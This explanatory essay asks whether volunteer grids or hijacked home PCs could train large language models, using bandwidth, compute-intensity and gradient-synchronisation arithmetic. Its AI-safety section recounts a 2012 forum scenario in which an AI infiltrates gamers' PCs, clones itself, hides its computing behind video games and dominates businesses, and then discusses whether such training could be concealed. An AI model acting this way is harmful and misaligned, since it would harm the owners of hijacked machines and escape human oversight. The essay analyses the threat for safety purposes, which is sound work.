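# Whether volunteer computing grids could train large AI models

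## Volunteer grids and the training of large models

A volunteer grid is a large number of private computers whose owners lend them to one project over the internet. Each owner installs a small program that runs the project's calculations on the processor when the owner is using it little. Scientists have run such grids since the mid-1990s, at first to find large prime numbers and later to simulate proteins, model the climate and search radio recordings for signals from other civilisations. The most widely used software for this is BOINC, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began writing in 2002.

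Training a large AI model also takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the long-standing view that the idle machines of a volunteer grid can't do it now needs qualifying. That view arose because the machines sit behind home internet connections, while training as the large laboratories do it needs thousands of chips that exchange data continually. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a language model with 8.6 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) which 330 contributed nodes trained over 40 days. Most of the nodes were consumer graphics cards on internet connections, and their owners joined and left throughout. The model is small by the standards of 2026, and the run didn't work the way a BOINC project does.

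### One job, from request to result

SETI@home, the best-known volunteer grid, launched in May 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for artificial signals. At its peak it had about a million active participants. In *SETI@home*, Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe the project in enough detail to follow a single job.

A program at Berkeley cuts the telescope's recording into pieces, each covering a narrow band of frequency and lasting 107 seconds. Each piece is about half a megabyte before encoding. The BOINC client, which the volunteer has installed, contacts the project's server, reports the machine's hardware and software, and requests work. The server picks a job that suits the machine. The client downloads the input file, along with the analysis program if it lacks the current version, and checks that the files are intact.

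The machine then computes alone, and even a tiny file requires a long calculation. The signal from a transmitter on a moving planet would drift in frequency at an unknown rate, so the program repeats its search at as many as 123,000 drift rates. On Windows, the median job took 8,229 seconds (about two and a quarter hours) on an ordinary processor and 548 seconds on an NVIDIA graphics card with the most used version of the software. When the job is done, the client uploads a list of detections and requests the next one.

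Anderson (2019) explains in *BOINC* that a project can send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the answer only if they agree, with fewer checks for machines that have a good record. Each job also has a deadline, which may be weeks away. If a volunteer switches the machine off for good, the server reissues the job to someone else after the deadline, and nothing else in the project has to wait for it.

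The BOINC client starts every contact, and it contacts only servers. This lets BOINC work behind home firewalls, which usually block incoming connections. It also means that volunteers' machines exchange no data with each other. At SETI@home, sending out jobs saturated the laboratory's own 100 megabit per second connection, and the project had to rent one ten times as fast.

Folding@home, the other famous case, simulates how proteins fold, and in 2020 its volunteers briefly supplied more than 10^18 operations per second. It was developed on its own software but relies on the same kind of work. David Anderson, the founder of BOINC, said in a mid-2000s ACM Queue interview, *A Conversation with David Anderson*, that volunteer computing works best for applications that move little data between processors. He expected this limitation to shrink as the internet got faster. The later BOINC paper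 still lists jobs with a very high ratio of communication to computing as a poor fit, along with jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or storage. It recommends volunteer grids for long streams of jobs where the number finished per day matters but the wait for any particular job does not.

### One step of training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training usually starts with random parameters and improves them in many small steps.

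In each step, the training program draws a batch of text, often millions of tokens in a large run. The forward pass runs this text through the network's layers in order. Each layer combines its input with its own parameters and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and a single number, the loss, measures how badly these predictions match the real text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These numbers, one per parameter, form the gradient. The program uses the gradient to shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

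Each training step starts from the parameters updated by the previous one, so it can't begin until that step has finished. This is the main difference from SETI@home, where volunteers can analyse the pieces of a recording in any order.

A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass costs about twice that, because each layer needs two calculations of the same size: how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's input, which the layer before needs for its own corrections. Together this makes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

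training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. Otherwise the rule is good enough for estimates of scale.

The 8.6-billion-parameter model in *Agora* was trained on 500 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion, or 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Korpela and colleagues put the total for SETI@home at roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, which, counting operations alone, is enough for more than twenty such runs. Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. That took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or sixty times the SETI@home total.

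This is why one training run uses thousands of chips. An NVIDIA H100, the chip Meta used, sustains perhaps 400 trillion operations per second in training, and a single one would take about 2,900 years to train Llama 3 405B. Meta used 16,384 of them, which cuts the time to around two months. But the training steps still have to run in order, so the chips must share the work within each step instead of each taking a different one.

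### Sharing a step between machines

In data parallelism, each node (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds the whole model and runs the forward and backward pass on its own share of the batch to compute a gradient. The nodes then average their gradients so that they all apply the same update and their copies of the model stay identical. This exchange is called synchronisation, and its size depends on the model and not on how much text a node has processed, because the gradient has one number for every parameter. In the standard form, synchronisation happens at every step, so faster nodes have to wait for the slowest. Each node also needs enough memory for the model, its gradient and the optimiser's records, which for large models is more than any single chip has.

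Pipeline parallelism gets around the memory problem by giving each node only some of the layers, so no node has to store the full model. The node with the first layers processes a small part of the batch, sends the activations to the node with the next layers, and starts on another part while later nodes process the first. In the backward pass, the nodes send gradients in the opposite direction. This requires data to cross every boundary between nodes for each small part of every batch. If a node disappears and no other holds the same layers, the pipeline stops.

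Large runs combine data and pipeline parallelism with other kinds, such as tensor parallelism, which splits the individual multiplications within a layer. Tensor parallelism requires so much communication that engineers normally keep it inside a single server. Avraham and colleagues judged that only data and pipeline parallelism could be made to work over the internet. They used seven pipeline stages, with several nodes holding copies of each, and changed how nodes communicate for both kinds of parallelism.

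They had to change it because of the network links. By their account, large-scale training relies on connections of hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds. For participants connected over the internet, they assume hundreds of megabits per second and round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Many home connections are slower, especially for uploads, where tens of megabits per second are common. A home node therefore has roughly a thousandth of the bandwidth, and each message takes at least ten thousand times as long to arrive.

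Sending one gigabyte takes a node 0.02 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 80 seconds at 100 megabits per second. A SETI@home machine that waited 80 seconds before a job of two and a quarter hours would lose about one percent of its time. A training node that computes its share of each step in one second would then wait 80 seconds before starting the next. Adding volunteers doesn't shorten this wait, because each new node also has to send a gigabyte.

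### Running a finished model

For a volunteer grid, running a model is a very different problem from training one. Running a trained model takes only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The parameters stay fixed, so separate copies have no gradients or updates to synchronise. If the model fits in one machine's memory, answering a request is much like a BOINC job, because the machine receives a little text, computes alone, and returns a little text.

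Running a model is harder when it doesn't fit on one machine. Several machines then have to hold different layers, as in pipeline parallelism. A language model generates one token at a time, so each new token has to pass through the whole chain. Ten links of 50 milliseconds each add half a second per token. This is slow for a conversation but tolerable for work that nobody is waiting for, and the machines can process many requests at once.

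A group of home computers that could not realistically train a given model might therefore still run many copies of it once someone has trained it elsewhere.

### How the question came up in AI safety

An early version of the dispute took place in 2012 in the comments on a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI. The post, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised an organisation that worked on those risks. One commenter imagined an AI that learns to make video games, uses them to get into players' PCs, clones itself millions of times and goes on to dominate many businesses. Another replied that it might as well do what criminals already do and infect Windows PCs to form a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. But this second commenter argued that splitting a computation over many machines is hard.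 The nodes can spend more time synchronising than working, and bandwidth and latency soon become the limit, which the commenter said is why companies like Google build their own data centres.

The first commenter conceded most of this, having made similar arguments before, but replied that the AI in the story was a society of separate minds, each small enough to run on one gaming PC, rather than one computation spread over the internet. The commenter added that human organisations cooperate over far slower channels than the internet. The commenter guessed that a general AI could run on 10 to 100 of the best graphics cards of 2012, or about one card of 2020, and the critic offered to bet against that.

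Much of this disagreement disappears when training a model is distinguished from running one. The need for synchronisation is a strong objection to training a single large model on scattered PCs, at least with the methods of the time, but a weak objection to running copies that each fit on one machine. The proposal started from a finished AI and did not explain where the computing power to train a better one would come from, except that the AI would later buy or build its own data centres.

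The two commenters also touched on three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a large model can be trained over slow links and on unreliable machines without wasting nearly all of their time. The critic's points about synchronisation belong here. The second question is whether enough machines can be found. Neither commenter expected much of botnets. The scenario's author dismissed them as "computational chump change", and the critic thought the botnets of the day far too weak to take over businesses and get data centres built. The author did consider players' home PCs a good starting resource, though one that data centres would soon overtake. A third participant thought that volunteer projects had already shown how readily people give away spare capacity. The third question is whether the training can be hidden. The critic observed that owners whose infected PCs slow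 down will have them wiped or buy new ones, and the scenario's author liked video games partly because they gave the AI an alibi for the computer time it used.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The run in *Agora* is good evidence that the method can work for a model of 8.6 billion parameters, but it was public and its contributors had chosen to take part, so it is not evidence that anyone could do the same in secret. Projects also differ in whom they must hide from. A volunteer project does not need to hide from the owners of its machines, though it might still escape the notice of a regulator who watches only large data centres. A botnet must hide from the owners as well, and the more machines it takes over to make up for slow links, the more owners might notice.

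## Compute-bound and data-bound work

A job is compute-bound if the processor limits its speed, and data-bound if data transfer does. To tell which applies, compare the job's compute intensity, which is the number of operations it performs per byte sent or received over the network, with the machine's operations per second divided by the bytes per second its connection carries. If the job's compute intensity is higher than the machine's ratio, the processor stays busy. If it is lower, the processor spends part of its time waiting for data.

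A machine that does a billion operations per second on a connection of 100,000 bytes per second can do 10,000 operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte. A job that needs 50,000 operations per byte keeps the processor busy and uses a fifth of the connection, while a job that needs 2,000 fills the connection and leaves the processor idle 80% of the time.

### Gray's break-even

In *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003), Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, compared the prices of computing and network traffic to work out when sending a task to a distant computer saves money. Even if that computer is free, network traffic costs money, so the task has to save more in computing than it costs in traffic.

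Gray's price list included a 2 GHz computer for $2,000 and an internet connection of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) for $100 a month. On these prices, one dollar bought about 10 trillion instructions or about one gigabyte of traffic. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even:

10^13 instructions ÷ 10^9 bytes = 10,000 instructions per byte

Sending a task to other computers costs more than it saves if the task does too little computing per byte of network traffic. Gray thought a task needed about 30,000 instructions per byte before sending it away became really attractive, though the article's conclusion puts the figure at 100,000.

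These numbers are rough. On the same list, a dollar buys eight hours of processor time, in which a 2 GHz processor completing one instruction per cycle would execute nearly 60 trillion instructions, not 10 trillion. Gray warned that the figures were accurate only to within a factor of three, but this gap is nearly sixfold. The break-even is best treated as a range from 10,000 to 100,000. Most of Gray's examples are far enough outside that range that the uncertainty doesn't matter.

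SETI@home is the extreme case of compute-bound work. Its program computed for about 12 hours on half a megabyte of input. At Gray's prices, that is $1.50 of computing for a twentieth of a cent of network traffic. Gray estimated that the whole project used about a million dollars of traffic and more than a billion dollars of processor time. The volunteers also paid for about $100 million of electricity.

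At the other end, sending someone a 100-megabyte file costs ten cents, and the network accounts for 99% of that. Loading data into a database takes about 1,000 instructions per byte, which is also too few to break even. The software that finds stars and galaxies in the images of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey needs about 10,000 instructions per byte, which is right at the break-even point.

Film rendering shows that large files don't by themselves rule out a grid. A frame of *Toy Story 2* was a 200-megabyte image, but it took several hours to compute, at 200,000 to 600,000 instructions per byte. Gray suggested that a studio could send a 50-megabyte task to a remote machine, let it compute for ten hours and get the image back.

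The query and result of a DNA database search are small, but the machine needs the database, which was 40 gigabytes in Gray's example. Sending it cost $40, while most searches took a few minutes of computing worth about a cent. Sending the database is therefore worthwhile only for a very long search, such as one of 7,720 hours, or if the machine keeps its copy and reuses it for thousands of searches. Gray preferred dedicated servers that hold the database permanently.

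### Traffic between the workers

One of Gray's examples passes the test easily but still doesn't suit a grid. A Cornell Theory Center program that simulated how a crack spreads through a mechanical object took in about 100 megabytes, produced 10 gigabytes and used more than seven years of processor time. That is over a million instructions per byte, a higher ratio than film rendering, yet Gray concluded that the program had to run on a tightly connected cluster.

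The reason is how the work divides. SETI@home's pieces are independent, but a simulation like the one at Cornell covers the object with a mesh and gives each machine a region of it. What happens at the edge of one region depends on the region next to it, so the machines have to exchange boundary values repeatedly as the crack advances. The 10 gigabytes of output do not include this traffic.

Gray's prices also suggest how much data the machines could exchange before a grid stopped making sense. Seven years of processor time cost about $7,700, the price of 7.7 terabytes of internet traffic. Input and output together use about ten dollars of this. If 100 machines ran the job for 26 days, the rest would allow each an average of about 35 kilobytes per second. Gray estimated that traffic was 10,000 times cheaper in a Beowulf cluster, a set of ordinary PCs on a fast local network. The ACM Queue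 version of the article lists 10 terabytes of local traffic for a dollar, which lowers the break-even point to one instruction per byte.

Compute intensity has to count all the data a machine sends or receives, whether it is exchanged with the project's server or another worker. Dividing a job's total arithmetic by only the size of its input and output can give an answer that is wrong by orders of magnitude. This mistake is easy to make with model training, where the text and the finished model are the obvious input and output, but the nodes also exchange corrections throughout.

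The ratio doesn't account for latency. Suppose two machines running a simulation must exchange a few bytes after each step before either can continue. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a million steps add about 14 hours of waiting, regardless of processor speed or bandwidth.

### The volunteers' connections

Gray's comparison is about money, but volunteers have usually already paid for their computer and internet connection. The practical question for them is whether the connection can transfer data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

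In the mid-2000s, researchers analysed measurements of more than 330,000 computers in the SETI@home pool. They used a quantity that suits this question better, the data rate R, which is the number of megabytes an application moves per 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP. A machine running at 1 GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP per second) does that much computation in an hour, so on such a machine R is the number of megabytes moved per hour. A high R means a low compute intensity.

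A connection of 1 Mbit/s carries 125,000 bytes per second, or 450 megabytes per hour. For a 1 GFLOP/s machine on this connection, the critical value of R is therefore 450. Above it, the processor has to wait for data. In terms of compute intensity, this is

3.6 × 10^12 FLOP ÷ 450 million bytes = 8,000 FLOP per byte

This figure is close to Gray's 10,000, which he calculated from prices rather than speeds. The agreement is partly luck, but both calculations are for an ordinary PC of the 2000s with a 1 Mbit/s connection.

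The critical value assumes that the machine can transfer data and compute at the same time. *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson, 2011) notes that BOINC allows this, so a machine can fetch the input for its next job while it works on the current one. This works because the jobs are independent. If a machine needs the result of an exchange before it can continue, it sits idle for the whole transfer, even when R is far below the critical value.

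SETI@home's R was about 0.04, assuming a 1 GFLOP/s machine took 12 hours to process half a megabyte. The researchers found that much of the pool could serve applications with an R of 10 to 100, which would move hundreds or even thousands of times as much data per operation as SETI@home did. Evidently, something other than the volunteers' connections limited grids to jobs with tiny files.

The calculation left out the project's server, though, which all the volunteers' computers connect to. At an R of 100, a 1 GFLOP/s machine moves 100 megabytes per hour, or about 0.2 Mbit/s, which its owner would hardly notice. If all 330,000 computers did this, the server would need to handle about 73 gigabits per second. SETI@home had filled a 100 Mbit/s connection with its half-megabyte jobs.

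### ATLAS@Home and other data-heavy projects

ATLAS@Home ran into this limit. The project simulates particle collisions for ATLAS, one of the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and has been part of LHC@home, CERN's volunteer grid, since 2017. *A New Volunteer Computing Model for Data-Intensive Applications* (Alonso-Monsalve, García-Carballeira and Calderón, 2017) describes jobs with up to 100 megabytes of input and about 100 megabytes of output, all of which passed through one server. In the paper's simulation of the project, that server became saturated at about 1,200 volunteer machines, while the real project had about 3,200 active machines.

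One proposal is to let some volunteers' machines store input files and pass them on to others. In a simulation, 30% of the machines did this, keeping three copies of each file among them. Without them, the project would have needed about four times its existing server capacity to do the same amount of work. A machine that serves files has to accept incoming connections, so its owner may have to open a port in the firewall, which BOINC does not normally require. The evidence for the proposal comes only from simulation. The simulator reproduced the real project's computing speed to within 2.3%, but that check covered only the existing design, in which volunteers' machines do not share files.

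Other projects handled their data in less drastic ways. Einstein@Home uses 40-megabyte input files, but it can send the same file to many volunteers, and servers at several partner institutions hold copies. BOINC's locality scheduling preferentially sends each job to a machine that already has the file it needs. This eases the DNA database problem because one download can serve many jobs. Climateprediction.net works with scientists in several countries and has volunteers upload their results directly to those scientists' servers, as Anderson describes in the later BOINC paper.

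ATLAS@Home relied on caching. Its simulation software is large, so the version for virtual machines comes with the software already stored, and each job downloads only the data specific to it. Cameron, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Advances in ATLAS@Home towards a major ATLAS computing resource* that a Linux version released in 2017 let all the jobs on one machine share a single cache. It also removed the virtual machine, which made it much easier for data centres to contribute idle computers. By 2018 data centres supplied about 85% of the project's computing and traditional volunteers 15%. The developers wanted to use idle machines, not to escape home connections, but the project's growth in this period is weak evidence for what home computers can do with data-heavy work.

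The remaining volunteers noticed how much data the jobs moved. On the project's message board, wujj123456 (2023, *Latest ATLAS jobs getting much larger in download size?*) reported that each job's input file had grown from 250 megabytes to about 1.1 gigabytes. Another volunteer, Bernhard (2023, *Which LHC applications are less network-intensive than ATLAS?*), estimated that a mix of LHC@home jobs moved half a gigabyte per day in each direction for every processor core when using a local proxy, a program that stores repeated downloads so that they cross the internet only once.

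Bernhard's estimate allows a rough calculation of R. Anderson's figures for BOINC's volunteers in 2018 work out to about 3 GFLOP/s per core. A core at that speed does about 500,000 FLOP for each byte it sends and about as many for each byte it receives, so R is about 14 when both directions count. This is at the low end of the range that the SETI@home pool could have served in the mid-2000s. ATLAS@Home strained its server and annoyed people with limited data plans, but it was still clearly compute-bound on the volunteers' side.

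### A graphics card on a home connection

All of these calculations assume ordinary processors. A modern graphics card gives a very different result.

The RTX 5090 belongs to NVIDIA's current generation of consumer cards. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*, rumours in late 2026 put the next generation in 2028. NVIDIA lists a peak of 209.5 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training. Real programs don't reach the peak, and 40% of it, or about 84 trillion FLOP/s, is a reasonable assumption. A typical home upload speed is around 60 Mbit/s according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, by a research group that tracks trends in AI. This is 7.5 million bytes per second, so the card's threshold is

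84 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 7.5 × 10^6 bytes/s ≈ 11 million FLOP per byte

The same calculation gives about 9 million for the older RTX 4090, whose peak is 165.2 trillion FLOP/s, and 3.3 million for the cheaper RTX 5070. The slower cards are easier to keep fully used only because they do fewer operations per second.

Home connections vary a lot, and downloads are usually faster than uploads. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* (2026) gives medians of 92 Mbit/s down and 39 up for desktop computers. ISPreview (2026) cites SpeedOf.Me figures of 33.9 down and 19.9 up for all devices worldwide. Good fibre connections are much faster. IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* (2026) gives medians of about 375 down and 321 up for AT&T Fiber customers in the United States. The thresholds for an RTX 5090 at 40% of its peak are as follows.

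| Connection | Upload (Mbit/s) | FLOP needed per byte sent | Download (Mbit/s) | FLOP needed per byte received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, all devices (ISPreview) | 19.9 | 34 million | 33.9 | 20 million |
| Median desktop (SpeedOf.Me) | 39 | 17 million | 92 | 7.3 million |
| Typical home upload (Epoch AI) | 60 | 11 million | – | – |
| AT&T Fiber median (IEEE ComSoc) | 321 | 2.1 million | 375 | 1.8 million |

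As ISPreview points out, speed tests also reflect slow Wi-Fi and cheap packages, so some of these homes could have faster connections than the figures suggest. Even so, every threshold in the table is above a million.

A job has to meet the threshold for both download and upload. If the input is large and the result is small, only the download matters much. When machines send each other about as much as they receive, upload speed is usually the limit, so their faster download speed doesn't help.

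The graphics card computes 84,000 times as fast as the 1 GFLOP/s machine, but its connection is only 60 times as fast as the old 1 Mbit/s one, so the threshold has risen about 1,400-fold, from 8,000 to 11 million FLOP per byte. SETI@home would still clear it, because 12 hours of work for the old machine on half a megabyte comes to about 86 million FLOP per byte. Work with the compute intensity of *Toy Story 2* or ATLAS@Home would fall below it. At 500,000 FLOP per byte sent, the 60 Mbit/s upload would hold the card to less than 5% of the speed assumed here, though the card would still do several thousand times as much work as the old PC.

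The rise is due to graphics cards. The average computer in BOINC's pool had 16.5 GFLOP/s from its CPU in 2018, which gives a threshold of 2,200 FLOP per byte on a 60 Mbit/s upload. That is lower than the 8,000 of the mid-2000s, because home upload speeds have grown faster than CPU speeds.

### Gray's caveat about prices

The argument depended on expensive telecommunications. Gray warned that it would fail if telecom prices fell faster than Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If they fell more slowly, the argument would become stronger. Telecom prices had fallen much more slowly than those of other information technology over the previous 40 years, and in 2003 Gray saw no obvious sign of a change.

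The RTX 5090 is a convenient test because it cost almost exactly as much as Gray's 2 GHz computer. It went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. At one instruction per cycle, Gray's computer did 2 billion instructions per second, and the card does about 40,000 times as many operations per second. This comparison somewhat overstates the card's advantage, because the card needs a PC around it and its 16-bit operations aren't equivalent to instructions on a general-purpose processor.

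For the network to have kept pace, $100 a month would now have to buy 40 Gbit/s. If it buys the median AT&T Fiber upload speed of 321 Mbit/s, the improvement since 2003 is about 320-fold. Gray was quoting the rate that large internet providers paid rather than a household's bill, but that difference could hardly close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

Redoing Gray's calculation with these numbers gives a break-even of about 2.3 million FLOP per byte, more than 200 times his original figure. Eight hours on a $2,000 machine still costs a dollar and now buys about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A $100-a-month connection with 321 Mbit/s of upload, used constantly, can send about one terabyte per dollar. The break-even is again close to the threshold calculated from speeds alone, which is 2.1 million FLOP per byte for the same card and connection.

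For graphics cards, telecom prices have fallen too slowly to undermine Gray's argument, which is now much stronger than it was in 2003. The argument has become weaker for ordinary processors, because their speed has grown far less than that of a good home connection. Training a large model needs the speed of graphics cards, so the stronger argument applies.

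## The data a training run has to move

A training run moves the training text and the gradients across the network, and also the activations if different nodes hold different layers.

A good test case for each flow is an RTX 5090 that trains a model with 8 billion parameters at 84 trillion FLOP/s and uploads data at 60 Mbit/s. It must do about 11 million FLOP for each byte it uploads to avoid waiting on the connection.

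### Training text

A token of English text is about four characters long and takes about four bytes to store, according to a rule of thumb that Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) use in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training. A model with N parameters does about 6N FLOP on each token, so the compute intensity of text is

6N ÷ 4 = 1.5N FLOP per byte

For a model with 8 billion parameters, this is 12 billion FLOP per byte, about 140 times the figure for SETI@home. The card would process roughly 1,750 tokens per second, or 7 kilobytes of text per second, which is about the most a 56 kbit/s dial-up modem could deliver.

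Even very small models involve enough computation per byte to keep the card busy. At the median desktop download speed of 92 Mbit/s, the card needs 7.3 million FLOP of work per byte received, and any model with more than about 5 million parameters exceeds that. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 124 million parameters.

The load on the project's server is also light. The run in *Agora* processed about 170,000 tokens per second across all its nodes, or 5.4 Mbit/s of text. Its 500 billion tokens come to about 2 terabytes, but no machine needed all of it. Avraham and colleagues split their text collection into 10,080 pieces and gave three to each program that fed text into the pipeline. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.5 gigabytes per program.

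Images and video carry more bytes per token than text. Suppose a model turns a 200-kilobyte photograph into 500 tokens. Each token is 400 bytes, a hundred times as much as text, but an 8-billion-parameter model still does 120 million FLOP per byte. Video can carry even more bytes per token. If the model samples one frame per second of a 5 Mbit/s video and turns it into 250 tokens, each token takes up 2,500 bytes, and the compute intensity falls to 19 million FLOP per byte. A model with 1 billion parameters would do only 2.4 million, and the card would spend two thirds of its time waiting for video.

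The load on the server would also be a problem, as it was for ATLAS@Home. A thousand cards training the larger model on this video would together download about 35 Gbit/s. But most of that data belongs to frames the model never uses. A project could extract the needed frames beforehand and send only those, or convert them into a more compact form. Training on video therefore takes more preparation, but the input need not rule out a grid.

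### Gradients

A gradient has one value per parameter, so for a model with N parameters and s bytes per value, it takes up N × s bytes. For 8 billion parameters and 4 bytes per value, that is 32 gigabytes. If each of 100 nodes sent its gradient to all the others, each node would upload 99 copies.

Large runs commonly use a ring exchange instead. Each of p nodes cuts its gradient into p chunks and sends data only to the next node in the ring. That node adds its own values to the chunk it receives and passes the sum on. After p − 1 rounds, every node holds the finished total for one chunk. The finished chunks then travel around the ring for another p − 1 rounds, until every node has all of them. Avesani and colleagues give the amount each node sends as

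2 × (p − 1)/p × N × s bytes

With two nodes this is one full gradient, and with many nodes it approaches two. Each node also receives as much as it sends.

If a node processes b tokens per step, it does 6Nb FLOP and sends about 2Ns bytes. The compute intensity is therefore

6Nb ÷ 2Ns = 3b/s FLOP per byte

The ratio of arithmetic to data sent does not depend on the model's size, because doubling the model's size doubles both the arithmetic per token and the size of the gradient. The ratio depends only on how many tokens a node processes between exchanges and how many bytes each value takes.

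With 4,096 tokens and 4 bytes per value, the result is about 3,000 FLOP per byte. That is 3,600 times too low for the card. It would have been too low even for the SETI@home PCs of the mid-2000s, which needed 8,000 FLOP per byte on a 1 Mbit/s connection.

Training a much smaller model helps little. Avesani and colleagues ran a GPT-2-like model of about 128 million parameters on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics card, and measured a speed of 105,000 tokens per second. In their example of eight such cards, each processes 65,536 tokens per step, which would take about 0.6 seconds at that speed. Each card then sends 448 megabytes, using 2-byte values. On a 60 Mbit/s upload that would take a minute, so the cards would be idle about 99% of the time, even though the model is about sixty times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter one. They do better than in the previous example only because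 each processes sixteen times as many tokens per step and sends half as many bytes per value.

The formula also assumes that a node can calculate and send data at the same time. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) describes this as possible in principle with almost no loss. In training, though, a layer's gradient doesn't exist until the backward pass reaches that layer, so the gradient exchange can overlap only with the backward pass.

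*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works this out layer by layer for 2-byte values. The layer's dimensions cancel, so a chip stays busy if it processes more tokens per step than its FLOP/s divided by its network bandwidth in bytes per second. The threshold is 2,550 tokens for a TPU v5p, one of Google's AI chips, or 850 if the chip uses its links in all three directions. For the home card, it is about 11 million tokens.

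Ordinary data parallelism slows down well before bandwidth falls to that of a home connection. *SPICE* (2026) trained models of 134 million and 551 million parameters on eight graphics cards in one machine, with an artificial cap on the bandwidth between them. Training with ordinary data parallelism slowed as the cap fell from 10 to 1 Gbit/s, and even 1 Gbit/s is about 17 times a typical home upload speed.

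### Eight billion parameters on a home connection

For the 8-billion-parameter model, one synchronisation requires each node to send

2 × 8 billion × 4 bytes = 64 gigabytes

Moving this data at 60 Mbit/s takes about 2.4 hours. The card needs 2.3 seconds to process 4,096 tokens, so it would be working less than 0.03% of the time. In those 2.4 hours it could have processed about 15 million tokens, and the older RTX 4090 could have processed about 12 million.

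These figures don't account for memory limits. At 4 bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the 32 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 5090, leaving no room for the gradient or the optimiser's records.

The run in *Agora* took about 60,000 steps. If a run of that length exchanged the full gradient of the 8-billion-parameter model at every step, the exchanges alone would take this long:

| Upload speed | One exchange | 60,000 exchanges |
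|---|---|---|
| 19.9 Mbit/s (worldwide, all devices) | 7.1 hours | 49 years |
| 39 Mbit/s (median desktop) | 3.6 hours | 25 years |
| 60 Mbit/s (typical home upload) | 2.4 hours | 16 years |
| 321 Mbit/s (AT&T Fiber median) | 27 minutes | 3 years |
| 400 Gbit/s (data centre) | 1.3 seconds | 21 hours |

Avraham and colleagues make a similar estimate, of tens of minutes per exchange at a few hundred megabits per second.

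One RTX 5090 with enough memory could do all the arithmetic for training on 500 billion tokens in about nine years. A grid of any size with 60 Mbit/s uploads would need 16 years just to exchange the gradients, so it would be slower than the single card.

### The limit on batch size

Compute intensity is 3b/s, so giving each node more tokens per step raises it. Keeping the home card busy with 4-byte values would require about 15 million tokens per node per step. But the nodes share one batch, and there is a limit to how large a batch is worth using.

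A gradient from a small batch is noisy because it reflects the particular text in that batch. Averaging over more text reduces the noise and makes each step more useful. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, there is little noise left to remove, and adding more text to each step mostly wastes computation.

Epoch AI's article on data-centre training, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, quotes a 2024 formula from Zhang and colleagues that puts the critical batch size at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of tokens in the whole run. For 500 billion tokens this comes to about 5.6 million, and the run in *Agora* used batches of about 8.4 million. A single home card would therefore need more tokens per step than the entire batch contains, which is why the grid performs worse than one card.

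The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* gives a theoretical argument that, once a model is large enough, making it larger leaves the critical batch size almost unchanged if the amount of data stays the same. Developers usually train larger models on more data, but by the formula, ten times as much data only triples the critical batch size.

Large batches have still helped in practice. In 2021, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues trained a language model with 40 volunteers (*Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*). They used extremely large batches so that the nodes could communicate less often, and each node added to the batch at its own pace. They also tested their method on ALBERT. The method suits that model particularly well because ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, which makes its gradient much smaller, relative to the computing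 involved, than an ordinary model's.

Diskin and colleagues also found that when all nodes must synchronise together, adding even one participant with low bandwidth can slow training by orders of magnitude. These estimates are therefore optimistic, because they assume an average home upload speed, while the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole ring.

### Epoch AI's two calculations

In December 2025, Epoch AI made the same kind of estimate for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per batch, training would take about 235,000 updates. Over a 60 Mbit/s connection, each exchange of 4-byte gradients would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

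As with the smaller model, this is slower than one card with unlimited memory, which would need about 1,200 years. DeepSeek-V3's large batch raises the compute intensity, but the model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, while the nodes exchange gradients for all of them. N cancels out of the formula only if the model uses every parameter once per token, so DeepSeek-V3's compute intensity is about 18 times lower than 3b/s.

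Epoch AI also worked out the largest model that nodes could synchronise within ten minutes on the same connection. The answer is about 600 million parameters:

60 Mbit/s × 600 seconds ÷ 2 ÷ 32 bits ≈ 600 million

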